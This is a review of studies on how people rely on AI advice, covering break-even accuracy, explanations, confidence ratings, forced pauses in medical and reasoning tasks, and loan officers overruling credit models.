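Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", but they say it is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. Wharton Executive Education (2026) makes a similar point in its account of the experiments, comparing deference to AI with the old habit of deferring to doctors, lawyers and financial advisers.

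Their figures make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be for access to it to do more good than harm. If the chatbot is right in a share p of cases, then, in rounded figures:

Accuracy with access = 71 × p + 31 × (1 − p) = 31 + 40p

Access to the chatbot makes no difference on average when people's accuracy with it equals the 46% they achieve alone. That requires 40p = 15, so p is 37.5% (about 36% with unrounded figures). The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so people with access averaged roughly 51% correct, better than they did alone, even though they accepted four-fifths of the wrong answers they saw.

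This calculation assumes that people treat the chatbot's answers the same way however accurate it is, which may not be true. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants who learned an AI's error rate followed its biased recommendations less. People might similarly learn to ignore a very poor chatbot, which would limit the harm, but they may rely too much on a very good one. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly and may miss the few errors those systems make.

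Even extremely careless people would do better on average with a very accurate chatbot than alone. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people got every question wrong when it was wrong, they would still answer about 64% correctly (0.9 × 71%), compared with the 46% they managed alone. If people were this careless at every level of chatbot accuracy, the chatbot would have to be right about 65% of the time for them to do as well as they did alone.

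The break-even point also depends on how well people do without help. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they were right.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
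| Break-even accuracy of the chatbot | 31% | 53% |

Participants with the bonus and feedback were better at resisting wrong answers, but they were also better at answering the questions on their own, so they needed a more accurate chatbot to benefit from it. The break-even figures are imprecise because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. The uncertainty in that result alone means the 53% could be anywhere from about 34% to 71%.

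The same experiment suggests that people could have caught more errors than they did. Participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers with the bonus and feedback, compared with 20% without them, and also followed slightly more of its right answers. The failure to tell right advice from wrong may therefore be partly due to a lack of effort or of information about past mistakes. Whether saving that effort is reasonable depends on the stakes, and participants without a bonus lost nothing by answering wrongly.

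The same reasoning gives a break-even point for doctors, which is the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from right advice. In Rainey and colleagues' study, X-ray readers gained 13.4 points from right advice and lost 4.8 from wrong advice, so the AI had to be right only about 26% of the time for them to break even. In the eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues, gains and losses were both about 16 points, so the break-even point was near 50%. The AI's accuracy was above the break-even point in both studies.

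These calculations count all mistakes equally. In medicine, an error caused by AI advice may be worse than one it prevents, for instance if the advice leads a doctor not to send a patient to hospital. If the harm from each correct answer lost in Shaw and Nave's first experiment were three times the benefit from each one gained, the break-even point would rise from 37.5% to 64%.

### How often the AI was wrong

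Studies of reliance have used advice with very different error rates.

| Study | Wrong advice | Origin of the errors | Measured performance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues, written patient cases | 11 of 21 (52%) | Planted | No |
| Qazi and colleagues, written patient cases | 3 of 6 (50%) in one group | Planted | No |
| Shaw and Nave, reasoning questions | About half | Planted | Yes |
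| Greubel and colleagues, choice of fund | About half | Planted | Yes |
| Rainey and colleagues, X-rays | 9 of 21 (43%) | The AI's own | Yes |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, simulated consultations | 98 of 260 (38%) | The AI's own | Yes |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of 40 (30%), after 10 right suggestions | Planted | No |
| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | 2 of 8 (25%) | Planted | No |
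| Hedman and colleagues, eardrum photographs | 3 of 21 (14%) | Planted | Yes |

Researchers plant errors partly because real ones can be too rare to study. If an AI errs 2% of the time, they would need 5,000 decisions to observe 100 responses to wrong advice, but only 200 if half the advice is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up by Qazi's group, also included deliberate errors in three of its six cases.

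A high error rate in the advice lowers overall accuracy, but it does not by itself raise the rate of over-reliance, which counts only the cases in which the advice was wrong. In the mammography experiment, where 30% of suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' average accuracy was about 62%. If only 5% had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, it would have been about 77%.

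Planted errors also change what participants can reasonably believe. The mammography experiment opened with a run of correct suggestions, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system when the errors began. Physicians who had used GPT-4o before Qazi's trial may have learned where it tends to fail, but that knowledge would not help them find errors the researchers had written. Such studies can show that convincing errors get past doctors, but they are less suited to showing that the doctors had a bad policy for when to trust advice, because the researchers deliberately made the usual grounds for trust misleading.

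The missing unaided baselines matter even more. Without their control group, Shaw and Nave would have seen only that accuracy was 39.5 points lower with wrong answers than with right ones. The control group shows that wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points and right answers raised it by 25.2. There is no reason to expect the same split among physicians, but a study that reports only the whole gap could be overstating the harm by a similar amount. All four studies in the table without a baseline are medical studies with planted errors, and they include the two with the most striking figures for over-reliance among doctors.

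Unrealistic tasks are another problem. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent experiments and argue that researchers largely neglect to reproduce realistic decisions. They also found that engagement with a task affects how people rely on advice, but that it takes effort. Participants with little at stake, such as Greubel and colleagues' savers, may not make that effort.

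In real work, people also have more information to check the advice against, such as the medical histories that physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study lacked. Gaube and colleagues add that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, and can then discuss it. An experiment that removes this information makes wrong advice harder to recognise, so it may underestimate how well doctors tell right advice from wrong.

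Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, go further and argue that researchers should look beyond reliance, trust and accuracy on the AI's own task, because these measures often don't show when an AI is useful to clinicians. A doctor might reject an AI's diagnosis of a blood clot but order a scan because of it, and the scan might reveal a tumour. Both standards would measure only whether she was right to reject the diagnosis.

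## Whether explanations and confidence ratings improve reliance

If people have trouble telling right AI advice from wrong, more information about each recommendation should help. An explanation might reveal faulty reasoning, and a confidence rating might show which recommendations need checking. Designers can also make people pause to think before accepting advice. These remedies take less labour than having a second person settle disagreements. They are also used during the decision itself, whereas the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had taken their AI course beforehand.

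A remedy that only trades one error for the other, as some of the warnings about AI's mistakes did, does not improve discrimination.

### Image explanations and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Each saw two cases without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations highlighting what had influenced the model.

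Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with AI, in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have revealed the model's bias. Yet they did little to protect clinicians from it. Those who saw the explanations did only 2.3 percentage points better with the biased model than those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Clinicians also did slightly better with explanations when the model was unbiased, so the explanations did not reduce over-reliance by increasing under-reliance.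 A highlighted area shows what influenced a model, but the clinician still has to work out whether that makes the diagnosis wrong.

### Written explanations from LLMs

LLMs can give their reasons in words, which should be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. A control group got no AI advice. The others saw advice from GPT-4, including its actual errors, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

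| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right (first on the list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists agreed when GPT-4 was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists agreed when GPT-4 was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues reported agreement separately for right and wrong explanations. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether a diagnosis was right.

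The figures support this only in part. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw a list, but about as many as those who saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, which could explain up to 5 of the 7.2 points separating the two single-diagnosis formats. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning persisted when the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. That restriction, however, removed the cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

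The radiologists also showed little sign of checking the reasoning. When step-by-step advice reached the right diagnosis through a faulty explanation, they agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was correct. Some may have recognised the right diagnosis without help, but they saw the advice first, so the study could not measure this.

The list seems to have encouraged over-reliance without making radiologists accept more good advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named diagnoses makes doctors less likely to consider others. But the list put a wrong diagnosis first in only seven cases, and the step-by-step advice was wrong in only four, so the difference may partly be due to the particular cases involved.

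### When people can check the reasoning

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a clearer benefit. They gave 80 people ten LSAT logic questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six of them. Each group of 20 saw the advice in a different form. In the table, "corrected wrong advice" means a person rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one.

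| Form of the advice | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with an LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The LLM's explanations reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. People who saw them were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Showing probabilities made people reject more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect. Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

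Explanations did not help with visual puzzles in which people find the missing panel of a pattern. In a study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%. In a larger study of such puzzles, people who saw LLM explanations corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

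One likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the text of a logic question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let people verify the advice. If they are right, doctors should benefit most from explanations they can check against something they trust.

### Cited sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested explanations of this kind. Their system, CORA, uses an LLM to answer dermatology questions and links its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions before seeing CORA's answers. They then judged whether each source CORA cited supported its answer, and gave a final answer of their own. Their accuracy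 rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The strict error rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that a source supported the answer.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 28 of 121 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) | 61 of 171 (36%) |
| Over-reliance | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

When sources seemed to support CORA's answers, physicians under-relied on them less but over-relied on them much more. The physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice (61) than by accepting bad advice (17), although Chanda and colleagues stress the danger of wrong answers that seem well sourced. Even when no source seemed to support CORA, it was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in which either it or the physician was right, so accepting more of its unsupported answers would have helped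 on average.

The sources were still informative. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them judged that a source supported its answer, and 65.8% when they did not. But no group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study cannot show whether the sources improved reliance. Physicians who found an answer convincing may also have been more likely to decide that a source supported it, although the researchers told them to judge the answer and the source separately.

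### Explaining credit decisions

An explanation can help people spot one kind of error and make another harder to spot. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed this in an experiment with 8,860 UK adults, reported in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Participants imagined they had applied for credit and decided whether to accept or challenge each of five algorithmic decisions, three of them wrong. They earned money for correct answers.

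One wrong decision was based on data that included a debt collection account the applicant did not have. Participants could find this error by comparing the data with the applicant's profile. The other two errors were in the algorithm's logic. It rejected one applicant solely because of debt collection accounts, without factoring in an income of £180,000, and rejected another without factoring in an income of £280,000.

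A control group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. The other groups saw which factors the algorithm had used and how much each mattered. They saw this information alone, with details about the data, or with both those details and the exact decision rule. The table shows how many people in the control group judged each decision correctly and how the other groups differed, in percentage points.

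| Decision | Available data only | Factors used | Factors and data | Factors, data and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant factors ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

Explaining the algorithm's logic helped people slightly with the error they could check, but made them much worse at challenging the logic itself, so over-reliance on faulty logic rose. It did not reduce under-reliance, since people were no better at accepting correct decisions. Yet the share who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision rose by 4 to 6 percentage points, from 72%.

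Much of the harm came from the decision rule. Adding it to an otherwise identical explanation lowered correct judgments by 12 points when the algorithm had put too much weight on one factor. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule makes sense, but they did not test this.

Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment does not show how people would do without one. The researchers also used their own simplified model of repayment to decide which rejections were wrong. A real lender might reasonably refuse someone with recent debt problems despite a high income, so accepting such a rejection was less clearly a mistake than overlooking false data.

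### What a calibrated confidence rating is

A confidence rating could show people when to doubt an AI's advice, even though it doesn't explain the advice. For this to work, the rating has to match how often the AI is right. An AI is calibrated if about 90% of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence are right, about 60% of those it makes with 60% confidence are right, and so on. If only 70% of its "90% confident" recommendations are right, it is overconfident.

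Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70% of cases, and this rate is the same at every level of AI confidence. The AI advises her on 100 cases and is right in 45 of the 50 easier ones and 30 of the 50 harder ones. She follows its advice whenever its stated confidence is above 70%, her own accuracy.

| AI's ratings | Easier cases | Harder cases | What she does | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
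| Calibrated | 90% | 60% | Follows the AI on easier cases only | 45 + 35 = 80 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 75% | Always follows the AI | 45 + 30 = 75 |
| Underconfident | 65% | 50% | Never follows the AI | 35 + 35 = 70 |
| Same rating for every case | 75% | 75% | Always follows the AI | 45 + 30 = 75 |

In the last row, the rating is always 75%. This is perfectly calibrated, because the AI is right in 75 of the 100 cases, but it doesn't help her tell right advice from wrong. To be useful, a rating must also be higher when the AI is more likely to be right.

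*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared the diagnoses of three models with those of dermatologists. The models' stated confidence did not match how often the dermatologists agreed with them. It averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 for every model and barely varied with the difficulty of the case. A clinic that referred patients to a doctor only when one of these models reported low confidence would miss many of the hard cases.

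### How people respond to stated confidence

People pay attention to confidence ratings, including misleading ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles in a judgment-first study. The simulated AI got ten right and labelled its confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the label was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the other five it was medium.

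Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels matched, but by only 2 points when they were misleading. The next table compares the odds of each error with the odds of the correct response, so a figure above 1 means the error was more common than the correct response.

| Stated confidence | Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
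| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence ratings made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, even when it was wrong, and low ratings led them to reject correct advice. Simply raising or lowering the stated confidence therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Ratings reduce both only if the AI is better than its users at recognising when it is wrong.

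The 20-point gain is probably more than real confidence ratings could achieve. Fregosi and colleagues judged calibration puzzle by puzzle and counted any confident error as miscalibrated. But a calibrated AI is wrong in one in ten of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence, so its users would still see some confident errors. All participants also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the differences in the table may be due to the puzzles.

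Participants rated the advice as more useful when the AI expressed high confidence (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it expressed low confidence (1.87). Their ratings depended much less on whether the label matched the answer (2.21 against 2.09). A company that judged its product by user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to make it express high confidence.

In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), telling participants that the AI's confidence ratings were unreliable did not improve their decisions. They trusted the AI less and under-relied on it more, whether it was overconfident or underconfident.

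*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found only two studies that tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain an AI was. In one, the information improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI conveyed high certainty. In a very small study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing an AI's predictions and uncertainty scores. They still agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. For half of those 12, the uncertainty score was misleadingly low.

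### Forcing people to think first

Explanations and ratings can help only if people think about them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs meant to make people do this, with 199 American crowd workers. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice with explanations and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

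Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, click a button to see it, or answer on their own first. Buçinca and colleagues call these last three designs cognitive forcing functions, after the checklists and diagnostic time-outs that hospitals use to interrupt hasty decisions. The table shows the results for picking the right ingredient, and combines the three designs because they did about equally well.

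| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people given wrong advice were still well below the 49% accuracy they achieved without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people did worse when the advice was correct. If three-quarters of the advice was correct, these averages imply that accuracy with that advice fell from about 72% to 67%. The designs therefore seem mainly to have replaced over-reliance with under-reliance.

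Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for immediate advice. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in this group. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The delays could also add up at work, since a radiologist who had to wait 30 seconds for advice on each of 100 scans would lose 50 minutes.

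### Adapting the display to a person's trust

A pause or an explanation may help more, and waste less time, if it appears only when people are likely to make a mistake. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems in a judgment-first design, with a simulated AI that showed its confidence. Participants learned the correct answer after each problem and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

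These trust ratings predicted doctors' later errors. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust seems to predict reliance better here than in the questionnaire studies, perhaps because the researchers asked about it just before each decision.

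Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI add a few sentences supporting its answer when trust was rated below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was rated above 8. The table shows the range of results across the tasks, compared with an AI that added nothing.

| | Support when trust was low | Counter-arguments when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
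| Both error rates added together | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The sum of the two error rates fell, so the displays did not simply trade one error for the other. These figures cover only decisions made at low or high trust where the person and the AI disagreed, so the gain over all decisions was smaller. In tests with a calibrated AI, using both kinds of explanation worked better than using either alone. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, possibly because they saw many persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

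A forced pause of ten seconds also reduced over-reliance among lay people whose trust was high. Some of the benefit of counter-arguments may therefore have come from the extra time people took to read them. When trust was low, showing the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds did not help, so the content of the supporting explanations probably mattered. Those explanations also slowed participants, who had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

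The evidence from doctors is limited to about 20 people per group, who diagnosed artificial patients and learned the right answer within seconds. Real patients' diagnoses may take weeks to confirm, so doctors would have less feedback on which to base their trust. The system also requires a measure of how much a person trusts it at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this from people's behavior in earlier problems, but their estimates were not accurate enough. For now, a hospital that wanted such a display would have to keep asking its doctors how much they trust the AI.

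## Whether loan officers do better by overruling credit models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the cases and participants had little to lose. As part of their job, loan officers decide whether to accept a credit model's recommendation, with their employer's money at stake. Several researchers have studied these decisions inside lenders.

### How a model and an officer share the decision

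A credit model uses an applicant's data to estimate how likely they are to repay, and may also recommend a loan amount and interest rate. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, explain that American lenders decide many credit card applications with little human involvement, but people still make the final decision on mortgages. One reason is that a lender stays liable for a mortgage that breaks the rules, even if the software recommended it.

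*Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes a typical arrangement for business loans. A scorecard gives each company a preliminary risk rating, and a bank manager then sets the final rating, which may be several "notches" higher or lower. A machine-learning model predicted the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. This suggests that their adjustments followed a pattern, but it doesn't show whether the adjustments made the ratings better at predicting repayment.

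Models can do better than people when each works alone. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. The algorithm and the human underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

To do better by overruling a credit model, an officer needs information that the model lacks. Economists distinguish hard information, such as income and past debts, from soft information, which is difficult to put into a database. An officer may learn in conversation that a shop's sales fell because of building work that has now finished, or that an applicant's children would help with repayments.

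### Outcomes that nobody sees

If an officer refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | Repayment observed | Never observed |
| Model recommends refusal | Repayment observed | Never observed |

A lender can check how loans turned out when officers approved applicants the model would have refused. When officers refuse applicants the model would have approved, there is no loan to track, so an officer who wrongly turns away good customers may never learn of the mistake.

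Repayment alone does not show that an approval was wise. Suppose a repaid loan earns a bank $1,000 and a default costs it $9,000. If an officer overrules 100 refusals and 90 of the borrowers repay, the bank only breaks even. Officers also change the size and price of loans, and when they do, nobody sees how the borrower would have done on the terms the model recommended.

### More freedom to adjust a credit limit

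Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, randomised how easily lenders could override a credit model, so that they didn't have to judge each override. They studied 428 companies that offered trade credit, which lets business customers receive goods and pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to pay on time and recommends a credit limit.

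At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave about half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. These companies were told to use it to incorporate their expertise and private information. The companies did not know they were in an experiment.

Lenders had already been departing from the recommendations, but their departures grew 18% more with the slider than without it. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, moving credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

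Customers' payment behaviour and later credit scores improved more at lenders with the slider than at those without it. The improvement in credit risk came only from customers that were private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. Costello and colleagues conclude that human judgment helps when there is very little public information about a borrower, and that the model already captures much of what firms reveal online.

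However, among private firms, lenders with the slider departed from the model significantly more only when the firm had no social media accounts. Lenders may therefore have failed to improve elsewhere because they hardly used their new freedom to depart from the model, not because they had nothing to add.

When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than those without it, but their sales orders grew more. These decisions would count as errors under a model built to predict late payment, but a supplier might accept some late payments in return for more business.

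The researchers followed the companies for only three months after introducing the slider. One of their measures of success, the later credit score, came from the service whose recommendations the lenders were overruling, and Costello sat on that service's advisory board.

### Contradictions in the model's reasons

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) examined what helps loan evaluators overrule an algorithm at the right time. In their field experiment, evaluators worked with an algorithm and saw either limited or rich information about applicants, with or without the algorithm's reasons. In all four combinations, evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

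ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that officers decided more accurately and fairly when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations. The researchers varied the information officers saw rather than urging them to disagree. In the accompanying interview, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from the few cases in which it was wrong and officers corrected it. When officers disagreed too often, their decisions got worse.

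Evaluators were better at choosing which of the algorithm's decisions to overrule when the factors it highlighted contradicted each other. Showing them the algorithm's reasons made their disagreements more accurate without making them much more frequent. Few of the explanations and confidence ratings tested on other groups had this effect.

The decisions were fairer in that fewer qualified applicants were refused, without a significant increase in approvals of people who later defaulted. This does not show that different groups of applicants were treated equally. The result also depends on how well the researchers could determine whether refused applicants would have repaid.

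*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had only extensive information or only the machine's explanations did not improve on the machine's decisions. When they had both, defaults fell significantly below the rate under the machine's decisions alone. They noticed new details about an applicant and connected them with others they had overlooked, which sometimes exposed a mistake by the machine. Their involvement also narrowed gender gaps.

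In both experiments, loan officers could improve on the model when they had plenty of information and could see the reasons for the model's output. The results conflict on whether officers can improve on it when they have little information.

### Profits with and without the officers' changes

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied far more extensive overrides at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on officers until 2020, then on AI alone until it brought officers back in 2023. Its AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

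The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers also lent more, at lower rates and for longer, than the AI recommended.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

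The officers' decisions earned about 9% more profit than the researchers estimated for the AI's decisions, but the officers approved 27% more credit. Profit was about 8.1% of approved credit under the officers' decisions and 9.5% under the AI's, so the officers seem to have earned more by lending more. Their changes also reduced the estimated profit on about 43% of loans, and the largest losses were bigger than the largest gains.

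Chen and colleagues had to estimate the AI's profit figure, because the company never made the loans on the AI's terms. They scaled the actual borrowing and repayments in proportion to the credit limit the AI had recommended. If the AI had recommended refusal, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. They also assumed that default would have been as likely under the AI's recommendation as under the officer's decision.

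In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu considers this last assumption the most troubling. If the AI recommends lending 100,000 yuan, but the officer lends 200,000 and the borrower defaults because the larger debt is unaffordable, the calculation assumes that the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too. It therefore misses the most important way an officer can do harm, and gives the AI no credit for a default that its recommendation would have prevented.

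The assumption also makes larger loans look good. A larger loan earns more interest as long as most borrowers repay, and the calculation leaves out any extra risk of default due to its size. Chen and colleagues reply that the company nearly always recovers what it lent, and that their results hold among loans with little risk of default. But they present the average gain as less important than the conditions under which officers add or lose value.

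### What distinguished the better decisions

Officers had to record their reasons for each decision, so Chen and colleagues could see what soft information the officers had used. The next table shows how much the officers' contribution to profit differed from their contribution on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Difference |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that family would support the borrower | +0.5 |
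| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.4 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.4 |
| An existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.0 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.7 |
| Company staff handling the application worked in a remote area | −0.6 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.5 |
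| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.5 |
| Officer decided close to a holiday | −0.4 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | −0.2 |

Chen and colleagues interpret the losses on borrowers with several lenders as algorithm aversion, reasoning that the AI is better at complicated cases and officers should have deferred to it. One officer told them that people with more than ten years of experience had better judgment than the model. But this is an indirect measure of aversion. An officer who doesn't distrust algorithms may still misjudge a complicated case, and one who asks to see a financial statement may just be careful.

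The gains from soft information are also uncertain, because the data contain only loans that officers approved. Liu points out that officers may approve an application because they have heard something favourable, so their notes partly reflect which applications were approved. According to the company, officers rarely refuse applicants the AI would accept, which would limit the problem. Liu asks for the number of such refusals, since the problem would be small if they made up less than 5% of cases but serious at 20% to 30%.

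In July 2024, the company began to give equal weight to how many loans officers approved and how many defaulted when it evaluated them. Afterwards, information about family support and business prospects added more value, and hometown ties did less damage. But the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion and fatigue grew. Once they had more responsibility for defaults, officers may have trusted their own judgment more, including where it was worse than the AI's. At about the same time, the company also separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these changes.

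### Reviewers who raise interest rates

The Chinese officers usually made loans cheaper, but human reviewers at LendingClub, an American online lending platform, made them more expensive. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) studied the platform's loans from 2007 to 2020. LendingClub randomly selected some borrowers for verification, in which a person reviewed the algorithm's decision. The researchers compared borrowers who went through this review with those who didn't but had identical recorded credit profiles.

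Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, and the increases predicted who would later default beyond what the algorithm's own rate predicted. Reviewers may have detected risks that the algorithm missed, or the higher rates may have pushed borrowers into default. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate the two explanations. They conclude that the increases mainly reflected existing risk that the algorithm had missed.

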